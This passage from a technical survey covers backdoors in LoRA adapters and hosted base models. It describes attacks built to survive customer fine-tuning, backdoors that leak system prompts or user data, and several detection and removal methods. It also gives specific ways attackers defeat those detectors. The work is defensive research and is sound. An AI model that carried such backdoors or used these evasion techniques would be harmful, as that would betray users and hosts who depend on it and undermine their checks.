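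These early experiments mostly used small classifiers. Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, poisoned models of 1.3 to 6 billion parameters that learn a task from examples in the prompt. They then trained all the parameters of one poisoned model, GPT-Neo 2.7B, on ordinary text for another 500 steps, about 0.1% of the 400,000 in its original training. The backdoor's success rate fell from 97% to 6% after training on books, 13% after web pages and 37% after Wikipedia. An unpoisoned model gave the attacker's answer 6% of the time.

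An adapter customer can't use this remedy, because it changes the base weights. The attack also had no special protection against later training. Its training objective included a penalty that kept the poisoned weights close to the original ones, which may have made the backdoor easier to remove.

More recent attackers plan for later training. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, describe P-Trojan, which chooses the trigger's words so that clean training supports the backdoor. A small training step on clean data changes the backdoor's loss by roughly

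−η × (clean gradient · backdoor gradient)

where η is the learning rate. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and the loss falls, which strengthens the backdoor. P-Trojan searches for trigger words that make the directions as similar as possible, measured at the model's last layer.

The researchers planted a backdoor that made the model refuse to answer, then trained all the model's weights in two rounds. The first round used clean examples of the poisoned task, sentiment classification. The second used mathematics and programming problems mixed with more sentiment examples. The table gives the attack success rate on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5.

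| Attack | At release | After the first round | After the second round |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rare-word trigger (BadNet) | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Trigger optimised for success at release | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Direct edit of the weights (BadEdit) | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

P-Trojan also kept a success rate of at least 99% on two smaller models. When the second round left out the repeated sentiment examples, the success rate on the larger model fell to 67% and its accuracy on sentiment fell to 81%. A customer who tries to preserve an old skill may therefore also preserve the backdoor attached to it.

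The gradient explanation is incomplete. The rare-word trigger on the smallest model had a positive similarity of 0.20, so clean training should have slightly strengthened the backdoor, but its success rate fell from 100% to 70%. Similarity at the last layer may only roughly reflect what happens in the rest of the model.

Cui and colleagues didn't test LoRA, but P-Trojan's success rate stayed at 100% when they froze part of the model during the second round of training. An adapter trained on a fully frozen base therefore probably wouldn't remove the backdoor by accident.

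Other recent attacks vary in how well they survive further training. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses the length of the input as the trigger and makes the model reveal the operator's hidden instructions. After further training on news classification, the attack's success rate fell to about 40%. The model's accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for one trained from a clean base, so the customer would not detect the backdoor through ordinary testing. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained poisoned base models on clean examples of agent tasks, in which a model browses websites and uses software tools. A trigger could still make the resulting agents send private user data to an attacker's server.

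*Watch your steps* (2025) describes an attack, FAB, in which the customer's training activates the harmful behaviour. The attacker simulates that training, as in PETA, but also trains the released model to behave well before the customer trains it. A host that tested only the base model would find nothing wrong, so it would need to test models after customers have adapted them.

### Customers who can't see the base weights

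A customer who can only send requests has few good ways to stop a backdoor. Kandpal and colleagues looked for prompts that would keep a poisoned model accurate while stopping its backdoor. The most accurate prompts also tended to have the highest attack success rates, so a customer who picks a prompt for its accuracy is likely to strengthen the backdoor. On the 6-billion-parameter model, the sentiment backdoor succeeded more than 90% of the time with each of the twelve prompts that the attacker hadn't used in training.

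One approach partly worked, which was to include the trigger in the prompt's examples but give them correct labels. This lowered the attack's success rate, though less in larger models. The customer would have to know the trigger to do this.

Customers who can train adapters are better placed, because the random-label defence needs no access to the base weights. It needs only a second adapter and the probabilities of that adapter's answers, which some training services provide. Zhao and colleagues didn't test it on a hosted service, but nothing in the method seems to rule that out for classification tasks.

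If the base is an open-weight model, the customer can download it and search it for backdoors with a method such as LMSanitator. However, the copy on the host's servers may differ from the public one. Comparing the two copies' answers could expose a crude substitution, such as a smaller model, but would probably miss a backdoor, because the answers would differ only on inputs containing the trigger.

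### Checking the provider's work

The attacker may be the provider or one of its employees. An employee could add poisoned examples to a customer's dataset, train the adapter and then delete the examples. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose AFTUNE, a system that would let customers detect this without seeing the model's weights.

Before any contract, the provider publishes a hash of the base model, which would change if anyone altered the model. The customer calculates a hash of the training data. During training, the provider divides the work into a grid of blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps, and saves the numbers that enter and leave each block. It sends the customer hashes of these numbers, so it can't alter them later without being caught.

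After training, the customer picks some blocks to check. A protected area of the provider's processor loads each one, confirms that the saved numbers match their hashes, and repeats the calculation. The customer learns only whether the results agree. Each block's output is the next block's input, so the checks form a chain back to the published base model and the customer's data.

The customer's chance of catching an attack depends on how many blocks the attacker altered:

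chance of detection ≈ 1 − (1 − π)^k

Here π is the share of blocks the customer checks and *k* is the number altered. If the attacker altered 100 of 1,000 blocks, checking ten at random gives a 65% chance of finding at least one altered block. If the attacker altered a single block, checking 10% of the blocks gives only a 10% chance of finding it.

A backdoor needs few examples. In a typical AFTUNE configuration, a block covers 128 examples (8 steps of 16), so the 90 poisoned examples that Souly and colleagues needed for their German backdoor would fit into one block. Putting them all in one block might weaken the backdoor, since random mixing worked best in those experiments, but this is too uncertain for a customer to rely on.

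A better strategy is to check every block that receives training data directly and skip those deeper in the model. Jin and colleagues report a 97.8% chance of detecting data poisoning this way when 10% of the examples are poisoned and the customer checks 10% of the blocks. That figure fits their formula only if the customer checks 10% of all blocks, which is about four-fifths of those that receive data directly. Checking all sixteen blocks that receive data directly would take about nine minutes for a LoRA run on Llama-3.1-8B with 2,048 examples, or less if several checks run at once. To catch an insider who edits weights deeper in the model, the customer would have to check the other blocks too.

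AFTUNE added a modest amount to LoRA training time, 16% to 17% on Llama-3.1-8B and 13% to 14% on Qwen3-14B. Storage is a bigger burden, at about 115 gigabytes for 2,048 examples on the Llama model. At that rate, auditing an adapter trained on 100,000 examples would require about 5.6 terabytes, while the adapter itself may take up less than 100 megabytes.

The alternatives are worse. Running all the training inside the protected area took 31 times as long as normal for a small vision model, and larger models didn't fit. Cryptographic proofs can avoid the need for special hardware, but Jin and colleagues cite a system that adds as much as 15 minutes for a single token from a 13-billion-parameter model.

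Even a provider that trains the model honestly could answer requests with a different one. AFTUNE can audit individual answers in a similar way. On the two language models, this slowed responses by 4% to 15% and stored up to about 4 megabytes per request. It also requires 32-bit arithmetic, because with a common 16-bit format, normal rounding errors were large enough to hide deliberate changes to the model's internal calculations. Using 32-bit numbers takes twice the memory, which is a serious drawback for a host whose main constraint is GPU memory.

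The customer also has to trust the protected hardware and keep the choice of blocks secret until the provider has sent all its hashes. As with hardware attestation, a backdoor already in the base model when the provider published its hash would pass every check. For an open-weight model, the customer could compare the provider's hash with a hash of the developer's original, which would reveal tampering by the host but not by the developer.

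### Adapter and base-model backdoors compared

| | Backdoor in one adapter | Backdoor in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Contributing training data, publishing an adapter or training one for a customer | Control of the shared weights, as their supplier or as an insider at the host |
| Reach | Requests that use the adapter | Potentially every request to the base model, whichever adapter it uses |
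| Uncertainty for the attacker | A publisher can test the finished adapter before release | The attacker has to anticipate the customers' tasks and training |
| Persistence | Until someone replaces the adapter; further training can change the altered weights | Through all adapter training, though some adapters may counteract it |
| Replacement | The customer can switch to another adapter | The host has to replace the base, and customers may have to retrain their adapters |

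The strongest argument for worrying about adapters before base models is that attackers can tamper with them more easily. Anyone can publish an adapter, and a data contributor may need only a few dozen examples to plant a backdoor. A host offers a limited number of base models and usually gets them from well-known developers. None of these studies tested whether an attacker could get a poisoned base model onto a major host.

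For an attacker with access to the base model, it is a more valuable target than an adapter. In the earlier reach calculation, a poisoned base model affected a thousand times as many requests as a single poisoned adapter. Attack success rates stayed near 100% after LoRA training, which suggests that freezing the base model would preserve much of that advantage. These success rates come mainly from classification tasks on models much smaller than those on current services. An adapter that greatly changes the model's behaviour might counteract more of a backdoor than one that only classifies reviews.

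Replacing a poisoned base could be fairly easy if a clean original exists. The poisoned copy may differ only slightly from the original, so existing adapters might still work, although each customer would have to test theirs. If the developer's only version is poisoned, the host has to switch models and every customer has to train a new adapter. A customer who finds a backdoor in an adapter can stop using it without waiting for the host.

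## Tests for detecting a backdoored adapter

The choice of test for a backdoored adapter depends on what the person checking can see.

| Who is checking | Training data | Adapter weights | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host that trains the adapter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Host that accepts uploads, or customer who downloads an adapter | No | Yes | Yes |
| Customer whose provider keeps the weights | Their own | No | Yes |
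| End user of a finished product | No | No | Yes |

A host that trains adapters also knows the rank, the learning rate and the number of training steps. These settings matter for tests on weights because they can change the weights more than a backdoor does.

### A classifier trained on other adapters

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) assembled 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters and trained neural networks to tell them apart. The networks use only the adapter's weights, so nobody has to run the suspect adapter. For each layer, the method multiplies *B* by *A* to get the full-sized updates to the query and value matrices, then stacks them. For Llama-2-7B this gives 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, about a billion numbers, whatever the adapter's rank.

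The classifier was right at least 98% of the time on adapters made in the same way as its training examples. This held for seven base models with up to 13 billion parameters, and for triggers as different as rare words, fixed sentences and a biblical writing style. An older method that examines a model's internal responses to test inputs scored 51% on a text-generation task, about the same as guessing.

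Sun and colleagues then applied a classifier trained only on ordinary LoRA adapters to other types.

| Adapter type | How it differs from ordinary LoRA | Accuracy |
|---|---|---:|
| QLoRA | Keeps the base model in 4-bit numbers during training | 100% |
| LoRA+ | Trains *B* at a higher learning rate than *A* | 99.0% |
| DoRA | Adjusts the length and direction of the weights separately | 99.3% |
| AdaLoRA | Changes the rank during training | 50.0% |

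A test's *AUC* is the chance that it scores a random backdoored adapter as more suspicious than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. For AdaLoRA the AUC was 0.000, so every clean adapter scored as more suspicious than every backdoored one. A classifier trained on AdaLoRA adapters was right every time, so the weights evidently do differ, but the direction of the difference depends on the training method.

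A classifier trained on one type of trigger also did poorly on the others, with accuracy usually between 50% and 64%. Training on three types and combining several classifiers raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%.

The classifier takes only attention matrices as input, so it would miss the backdoors in the merged adapters in *LoRATK*, which are only in the feed-forward matrices. To detect them, a host would need to train a version that also covers the feed-forward matrices.

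Sun and colleagues also considered attackers who knew the test. They trained their own copy of the classifier on the same data, then adjusted a finished adapter's weights until the copy labelled it clean. One method got 65% of adapters past the real classifier. Clean accuracy stayed at 97%, and the average attack success rate fell from 99.9% to 79%. A stronger adjustment got every adapter through but cut the average success rate to 45.5%, which Sun and colleagues regard as a considerable loss for the attacker.

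The 45.5% average is misleading because its reported spread is 48 percentage points, nearly the largest possible for that average. Some adapters must therefore have kept almost the whole backdoor while others lost it, and a publisher would release one that kept it.

A host also needs a new classifier whenever a base model's matrices have different dimensions. On Llama-2-7B, a classifier trained on 100 adapters reached 97% accuracy, and one trained on 200 reached 100%. Training 200 adapters is practical on a small base model, but much less so on the largest models that hosts now serve.

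### Reading a trigger from the weights

PEFTGuard's output is a yes or a no. In the November 2026 study that supplied the "Quartz ledger:" example, Khilar tries to recover the trigger itself, again without running the suspect model. If training has made a model respond to a particular token, the matrices that receive this token should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. The method therefore gives every token *k* in the vocabulary a score:

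score(k) = average length of ΔW·x(k)

Here ΔW is the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a clean fine-tuned model, and the average is over the matrices at one point in the network. The vector *x(k)* is the token's representation as it enters that layer. Khilar measures this vector by running the trusted base model.

In the payment example, the backdoor's update has a length of 3 × |*a·x*|. That is 12 for the triggered payment (4, 0, 1) and 0 for the clean one (2, 2, 1), so the trigger stands out at once. Real models are less convenient, because some tokens score highly in every fine-tuned version of the same base. The raw scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own scores in a handful of clean models:

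z(k) = (score(k) − average clean score) ÷ standard deviation of clean scores

The numbers below are invented to show the effect.

| Token | Score in the suspect | Average clean score | Standard deviation | *z* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| capital | 20 | 19 | 2 | 0.5 |
| tally | 5 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| ledger | 6 | 4 | 0.25 | 8 |

"Capital" has by far the highest raw score, but it scores almost as highly in clean models. "Ledger" is only two points above its usual score, but that is a difference of eight standard deviations.

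In the real experiment, the trigger's four tokens are "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon. The method scores the whole vocabulary at several points in the early layers, keeps each token's highest *z*, and discards punctuation and anything shorter than three letters. The top remaining token was "ledger". This is only a clue to the trigger, because the training data also contained harmless prefixes such as "Basalt ledger:". An auditor would still have to try likely phrases on the model.

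Khilar counted 14 ordinary backdoors across two small models, and the top token belonged to the trigger in all of them. The method still succeeded in 12 of 14 cases when the attacker left the first six layers untouched.

Two attackers who knew the method defeated it without weakening the backdoor. One kept the backdoor out of the first thirteen layers and filled them with random noise of a normal size, so that they looked trained. The method found none of the eight triggers, and every backdoor still worked. The other attacker added the trigger's score to the training loss, which kept that score low. Khilar tried this on two triggers at four strengths, and the method failed all eight times. The trigger still ranked first at one or more of the ten individual points in each of these models, so a list of the top candidate from each point would have included it. Khilar didn't measure how many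 false leads such a list would produce for clean models.

Training settings also caused errors when Khilar used the highest *z* only to decide whether a model had a backdoor. The test wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the updates to a standard size removed these false alarms.

Khilar tested only fully fine-tuned models of at most half a billion parameters, not LoRA adapters. The calculation would be easy for an adapter because the file already contains *B* and *A*, but it is not known whether a low-rank update leaves the same trace. The method also can't identify a trigger that has no token of its own, such as a grammatical construction or a writing style.

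### The size of the update

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle looked for a test that needs much less computation. Each rank-16 adapter in the study alters 196 matrices. Lelle measured the typical size of the entries in each *BA*, then calculated the standard deviation of these 196 sizes. The calculation takes less than a second without a GPU. The table gives the results in millionths.

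| Base model | Clean adapters | Poisoned adapters | Range, clean | Range, poisoned | AUC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4 | 30 | 102.4–105.2 | 106.2–111.9 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 19 | 57.8–63.2 | 57.3–64.2 | 0.645 |

On the 1.5B model, every poisoned adapter scored higher than every clean one. Poisoning raised the score by about 4.6, while clean adapters had a standard deviation of 1.1. On the 7B model, the ranges overlapped almost completely. Poisoning raised the score by only 0.5, against a standard deviation of 2.1, and most of the variation came from the random seed. Lelle tried 19 statistics of this kind, and none had an AUC above 0.70 on the 7B model.

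On Llama 3.2 1B, the same statistic did little better than guessing (0.556), but the average size of the updates perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. This is weak evidence, because a meaningless statistic would rank all three poisoned adapters above all three clean ones one time in twenty, and Lelle had many statistics to choose from.

Even the perfect result on the 1.5B model may not reflect the backdoor itself. Two further adapters, trained with 5 and 10 poisoned examples, scored 110.1 and 111.3. The trigger had practically no effect in either, yet both scored above the 107.9 average for adapters trained with 15 poisoned examples, in which it sometimes worked. Perhaps the statistic detects the contradictory labels in the training data, whether or not the model learns a trigger from them. If so, a clean adapter trained on inconsistently labelled data might also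 look suspicious.

The threshold also depends on the rank. The one chosen for rank 16 missed all three poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged all three clean ones at rank 32. A host can read the rank from an uploaded adapter and use a separate threshold for each rank, but it can't reliably find out the learning rate or the number of steps. The host should also include the multiplier α/*r* when measuring an adapter's size. Otherwise, a publisher could halve the measured size by halving *B* and doubling α, without changing the adapter's behaviour.

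A test like this therefore suits a host that trains the adapters itself, and so knows the training settings, better than one that accepts uploads. Even a host that trains its own adapters would have to calibrate the test for each base model, and for some models it may not find a statistic that works.

### Training a second adapter as a probe

A different use of weights is to train a new adapter on the suspect model and measure how much it has to change. Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, did this with image classifiers. A backdoor gives such a classifier a shortcut to the attacker's chosen class. An adapter trained towards that class should therefore need only a small update, in a direction similar to the existing weights. The auditor trains one adapter for each class *c* and calculates

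score(c) = z_alignment(c) − z_size(c)

where both *z* values measure how far the class is from the median class. If a class is 3 units above the median for alignment and 2 below it for size, its score is 5. The class with the highest score is the suspected target.

With 20% of the training data poisoned, the attacker's class had the highest score 86.7% of the time. Weaker poisoning was much harder to detect. In tests with ten classes and 1% of the data poisoned, the method returned about three candidate classes on average, and the attacker's class was among them 42% of the time, compared with 30% for three random guesses.

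Those figures are for backdoored models. The method also named a target class for 12 of 48 clean models (25%). Arazzi and Nocera also tested an attacker who knew the scoring method and trained the backdoor to avoid it. Detection became less reliable, so they relied on repairing the model instead.

This approach doesn't transfer easily to the adapters on a language-model host. It needs clean labelled examples and a list of possible answers, which a general chatbot doesn't have. The scoring would fail even on a classifier like Lelle's, which has only two answers, because two values are always equally far from their median. Their *z* values are therefore the same size however much the two values differ.

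### Trying possible triggers

A host that accepts uploads can also run an adapter and look for odd behaviour. Lelle tested the prompt-injection classifier this way, putting each of 21 phrases in front of known injections and recording how often the adapter labelled them "benign". Two numbers summarise the result: the average success rate over all the phrases, and the gap between the highest rate and that average. One adapter trained with 20 poisoned examples had a highest rate of 53% and an average of 9%, a gap of 44 points. The gap for a clean adapter was about 2 points.

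Lelle repeated the test on the same 4 clean and 30 poisoned adapters after removing phrases that resembled the trigger, a citation of an RFC. In each case, the threshold was just high enough to pass all 4 clean adapters.

| Phrases | AUC | Poisoned adapters found |
|---|---:|---:|
| All 21, including the exact trigger | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
| 20, including five other RFC citations | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
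| 15, with no RFC citations | 0.91 to 0.93 | 25 or 26 of 30 |

The tester doesn't need the exact trigger, because the model learned to respond to RFC citations in general. Even without any RFC citations, the test missed only adapters trained with 15 to 19 poisoned examples, whose backdoors were unreliable anyway.

These results carried over to other models better than the weight statistic did. With the threshold unchanged, the test flagged all six poisoned adapters tried on the 7B Qwen and all three on Llama, and passed the one clean adapter tried on each model. Llama had learned to respond to "per", which happened to begin many of the test phrases. The gap measure failed completely on the longer trigger about an administrator's authorisation, because unrelated phrases don't set it off. A defender who doesn't know the trigger could therefore get an AUC below about 0.92.

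The alarm threshold is also very low, at a gap of 2.5 points. The test uses 60 injections, so a clean adapter that let two of them through after one phrase, and none after the others, would have a gap of about 3 points and trigger a false alarm.

The adapters in these comparisons came from ordinary data poisoning, with no attempt to evade the test. A publisher who knew the list of phrases could train the adapter to ignore them, so a host would have to keep its list secret and change it often. The host would also need to know what a wrong answer looks like, which is obvious for a classifier that should catch injections but much less so for an adapter that gives advice.

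### Feeding outputs back as inputs

A tester who sees only a model's outputs can still try to make it produce its own trigger. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) describes a method in which the tester sends an ordinary prompt, then sends each answer back as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. The text tends to drift towards the fine-tuning data. One chain on Mistral began with "What is Python?" and discussed programming until the eighth step, when the model wrote "i need the database credentials with full access". This sentence set off the backdoor when it was sent back as a prompt.

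Hasan and Hossain trained rank-8 adapters on six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters and started twenty chains on each. Of the 120 chains, 23 (19.2%) set off a backdoor, across five of the six models. Repeating the same prompt ten times set off a backdoor in only one of the 120 cases. One successful chain is enough to find a model's backdoor, so a low success rate per chain can still find most backdoors. If each chain independently has a 5% chance, at least one of twenty will succeed 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰).

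Two of the five models had just one successful chain each, so a repeat of the experiment might well miss them. One of those detections is doubtful. It was a surveillance alarm for Llama, on a chain that started with "What is AI?", and the clean version of Llama set off two false alarms, both for surveillance. In one of these, the model had only listed surveillance cameras among the uses of AI.

The larger problem is that the backdoors were unusually easy to find. Of the 2,000 training examples, 1,600 were poisoned, compared with 25 out of 571 in Lelle's main attack. The triggers were ordinary requests such as "show my login credentials", which can come up naturally in a conversation, and the payload was the name of the attack, which a keyword search can detect. A model is much less likely to generate by chance a phrase like "Quartz ledger:" that makes up a small part of its training data,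 and a tester might not notice a payload that is only a wrong fact. The backdoors were not designed to resist this test, but a publisher could easily run it before release and keep only an adapter that passes.

This is still one of the few tests available to an end user, and it takes only a few hundred short requests. Hasan and Hossain found that chains of four steps would have caught the same five models with 60% fewer requests and no false alarms, although they chose that length after seeing the results.

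### Why most alarms may be false

When backdoored adapters are rare, a test can raise more false alarms than true ones, as Egler and colleagues' auditing agent would. Suppose customers upload 10,000 adapters and 10 have a backdoor. A test that detects 90% of backdoored adapters and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones would flag 9 backdoored adapters and about 100 clean ones.

| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
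|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 9 | about 100 | about 109 |
| Passed | 1 | about 9,890 | about 9,891 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only 9 of the 109 flagged adapters, about 8%, have a backdoor. The test is still useful because it narrows the search from 10,000 adapters to 109. But a host that rejected every flagged upload would turn away about eleven honest customers for each attacker. At the 25% false-alarm rate that Arazzi and Nocera measured on clean models, the test would produce about 2,500 false alarms.

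A false-alarm rate of 1% is also hard to demonstrate. If a test flags none of 300 clean adapters, its false-alarm rate is probably below 1%, since a test with a 1% rate would flag at least one of them 95% of the time. Lelle had four clean adapters in each main comparison and set the thresholds so that all four would pass. Even with thresholds chosen independently, a test that wrongly flags half of all clean adapters would pass four in a row about 6% of the time. PEFTGuard's test sets were larger, but their clean adapters came from the researchers' own training runs, and a host's customers would use a much wider variety of tasks and settings.

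A second test on the flagged adapters would help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, about 8 backdoored adapters and 1 clean one would remain. But an adapter with unusual training settings might be flagged by both tests, so the best second test is probably of a different kind, such as trying phrases on an adapter that a weight classifier has flagged. Khilar's method could also supply a candidate word to try, if it works on adapters.

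An attacker can also upload more than once. If each new version has an independent 10% chance of passing the tests, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten versions will pass (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so the host has a reason to limit repeated uploads. It also has a reason to keep the details of its tests private, because explaining exactly why it rejected an adapter makes the next attempt easier.

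## Tests for removing a backdoor or blocking its output

If a test flags eleven clean adapters for every backdoored one, most of the adapters it flags are worth keeping. If the base model is clean and nobody has merged the adapter into it, deleting a suspect adapter always removes its backdoor, because the layer's output returns from *Wx + BAx* to *Wx*. But the customer also loses the adapter's useful skill. The alternatives are to retrain the adapter on clean data, edit its weights, steer the model while it runs, or filter requests and answers.

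### Retraining on clean data

Further training on clean examples looks more promising here than for a poisoned base model, because it can change the weights that hold the backdoor. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* found the updates too weak to remove a backdoor from the base model. Results for backdoored adapters vary widely. Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, retrained adapters for three models on 300 clean mathematics problems, and the average attack success rate rose from 76% to 77%. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, used ordinary instructions, which lowered the rate from about 99% to 69% on a Gemma model and 65% on a Qwen model. Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, report a fall from 97% to 9%.

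That last figure overstates the benefit of retraining. Some of the backdoors in that study made the model comply with harmful requests. On Llama-3, retraining removed the trigger's effect by leaving the model unsafe even without the trigger. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 86% to 52% when the trigger was present, but rose from 3% to 52% when it was absent.

The choice of training examples also matters. Kim and colleagues trained on ordinary instructions that contained the trigger, paired with normal answers. A defender would have to know the trigger to do this. Afterward, four of the six backdoors almost never worked, but the two that put a secret key into generated code still worked 84% to 92% of the time. Those two may have survived on programming requests because the training instructions were general.

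### Removing a direction from the adapter

Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, study a defence called subspace projection, which edits the adapter without training it. The defender runs twelve ordinary instructions with and without some extra text at the end, and records how each adapted matrix's contribution changes. A unit vector *u* describes the main direction of that change. The defender then removes this direction from *B*:

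B′ = B − u(uᵀB)

Suppose the adapter in the payment example contains both the backdoor and a fraud detector. The backdoor adds 12 points to the approval score of a triggered payment, and the fraud detector adds 5 points to the rejection score of a fraudulent one. The trigger affects only the approval score, so *u* = (0, 1), and projection deletes everything the adapter adds to that score. This removes the backdoor's 12 points and leaves the fraud detector's 5 in place. Projection would also remove a useful skill that worked by changing the approval score.

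The main experiment used a rank-8 adapter on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The backdoor made the model write a command that downloads and runs a script. Projection cut the attack success rate from 60.4% to 0% on 240 prompts with various trigger-like endings, and from 70.3% to 0% on another 1,000. The projection took about five seconds on a laptop's graphics card.

Extra text that didn't resemble the trigger, such as a polite "thank you" at the end, worked just as well. Fu and Gao explain that *B* amplifies some directions more than others, so almost any change in the input shifts *B*'s output mainly along the direction it amplifies most, which the backdoor also used.

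Projection also removes the strongest direction of a clean adapter. When Fu and Gao applied it to one trained to give terse answers, the average reply grew from 56 characters to 119, most of the way back to the base model's 141. This is a serious drawback if most flagged adapters are clean.

Projection didn't always stop the backdoor either. A trigger based on double negatives still worked 54% of the time after projection. On Spark-X2.6-4B, the exact trigger worked every time before and after projection, apparently because the backdoor used all eight of the adapter's dimensions.

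A defender who knows the trigger can remove the backdoor more precisely. NEEDLE, proposed by Kim and colleagues, finds the backdoor's direction by comparing triggered and ordinary responses, then removes it from the model's weights. That direction overlaps with the directions involved in refusing harmful requests. In one test, removing it alone raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 points, but the rise was only about 6 points when four refusal directions were also protected. Across six backdoors, NEEDLE cut the average attack success rate to 1.7% on Gemma and 5.0% on Qwen. It was least effective when the payload was itself a refusal, leaving attack success rates of up to 15.5%.

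NEEDLE edits the whole model, but its formulas change each matrix by an update of rank five at most. A host could therefore, in principle, store the edit alongside the adapter and leave the shared base unchanged.

### Suppressing and erasing

A defence *suppresses* a backdoor if the trigger stops working. It *erases* the backdoor if the weights also retain nothing that would make it easier to restore. The attack success rate measures only suppression. To test for erasure, Fu and Gao merged each repaired adapter into the base model, attached a new adapter and trained it on five poisoned examples. All the versions below started with an attack success rate of 0%, and each figure comes from twelve prompts.

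| Starting point | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base model with no adapter | 0% | 100% |
| Adapter after projection | 100% | 100% |
| Adapter after removing six of eight directions | 0% | 100% |
| The same, refilled from a clean adapter | 0% | 25% |
| Retraining on 100 clean examples | 0% | 67% |
| Retraining on 1,000 clean examples | 0% | 42% |

Ordinary projection had removed only the largest direction, leaving 58% of the trigger's effect on the adapter's output, measured by size. This remaining effect gave the new training a head start. Removing six directions eliminated the head start but also removed two-thirds of *B*.

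One epoch of further training restored the backdoor, but the training data contained only the attacker's examples. An attacker who can train a model that way can backdoor the clean base in two passes, so the remnants of the backdoor saved only one pass over five examples. After three passes, every version in the table had reached 100%. The experiment doesn't show whether ordinary training on clean data would revive the backdoor, which is the more important question for most customers.

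Retraining resisted the new poison better than projection did, but it took 69 to 531 seconds, needed suitable data and overwrote the adapter's specialised parameters. The 1,000-example version seems to be an adapter that never had a backdoor, so its result shows the benefit of replacing a suspect adapter, not of repairing one. The refilled version is also partly a replacement, since six of its eight directions come from a clean adapter. In a larger test with fifty prompts, the refilled version's rate after two passes was 43%, close to the 1,000-example version's 42%.

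Reactivation hardly matters for a host that keeps adapters fixed, because answering requests doesn't change any weights. A suppressed backdoor stays suppressed, although a trigger that the defence missed will still work. Reactivation becomes a concern if a customer resumes training from the repaired adapter or merges it into a base model for new adapters, especially if outsiders contribute to the new data. The host should then test the adapter again after training.

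### Steering the model while it runs

The defence that Huo and colleagues propose, LoRA-Patch, leaves all the weights alone and changes the model's internal state as it generates text. It relies on the *refusal direction*, which the defender calculates at each layer from a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones:

r = average state on harmful prompts − average state on harmless prompts

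Removing the refusal direction from a chat model makes the model much less likely to refuse. The direction's *stability* is the cosine similarity between the base model's refusal direction and the adapted model's. A value of 1 means the adapter hasn't rotated it. On Llama-3.1-8B, a clean mathematics adapter rotated the direction moderately, while five backdoored adapters rotated it much further. Low stability is therefore a warning sign that the defender can measure without knowing the trigger.

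The evidence for this is narrow. Each model's comparison includes only one clean adapter, and all five backdoors made the model answer harmful requests, the behaviour that the refusal direction concerns. A backdoor that inserts a link or changes a label might not affect that direction.

To counteract the backdoor, LoRA-Patch adds a fixed vector to the internal state *h* in each of the last eight layers:

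new state = h + 1.1b + 0.6o

Here *b* is the base model's refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and *o* is the part of the adapted model's refusal direction that is perpendicular to *b*, also scaled to length 1. If *b* is (1, 0) and the adapted model's direction is (0.6, 0.8), the stability is 0.6 and *o* is (0, 1), so the defence adds (1.1, 0.6). It adds the same vector on every request, triggered or not, which amounts to a constant push towards refusing.

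| Base model | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Maths accuracy, before | Maths accuracy, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.8% | 39.0% | 72.3% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7% | 40.2% | 70.6% | 69.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.2% | 50.1% | 59.7% | 57.4% |

The small loss of accuracy depends on steering only the last layers. In tests on Llama-3, steering any earlier group of layers reduced mathematics accuracy to 2% or less. With adapters trained on commonsense questions, accuracy barely changed but the defence was weaker, cutting attack success from 75% to 60% on Llama-3.1 and from 79% to 71% on Mistral. An attacker who trained the adapter to keep its refusal direction close to the base model's also weakened the defence, lowering the average relative reduction in attack success from 56% to 22%.

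Calculating the vectors takes about 15 seconds, and a host could add them only to requests that use the suspect adapter. But reducing a backdoor's success rate to 40% or 50% of prompts only slightly inconveniences an attacker who can try several.

Fu and Gao report much better suppression for LoRA-Patch (0% attack success) and much worse for NEEDLE (27.5%). But they rebuilt both as edits to the adapter's *B* matrices, so these figures don't apply to the original defences.

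### Rejecting triggered requests

LoRAScan, developed at Michigan Technological University and two other universities, lets a host keep using an untrusted adapter but refuse the requests that seem to contain a trigger. It monitors *Ax*, the short list of numbers to which the adapter reduces each token's input. Obidov and colleagues found that triggers tend to make these numbers unusually large at a few tokens. For each adapted matrix, they calculate

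s = M × log(1 + M ÷ average)

where *M* is the largest size of *Ax* at any token in the prompt, and the average is over all its tokens. If five tokens each have size 1, the score is 0.7. If one of them rises to 6, *M* is 6, the average is 2 and the score is 8.3. If all five rise to 6, the score is only 4.2, because the increase isn't concentrated at one token.

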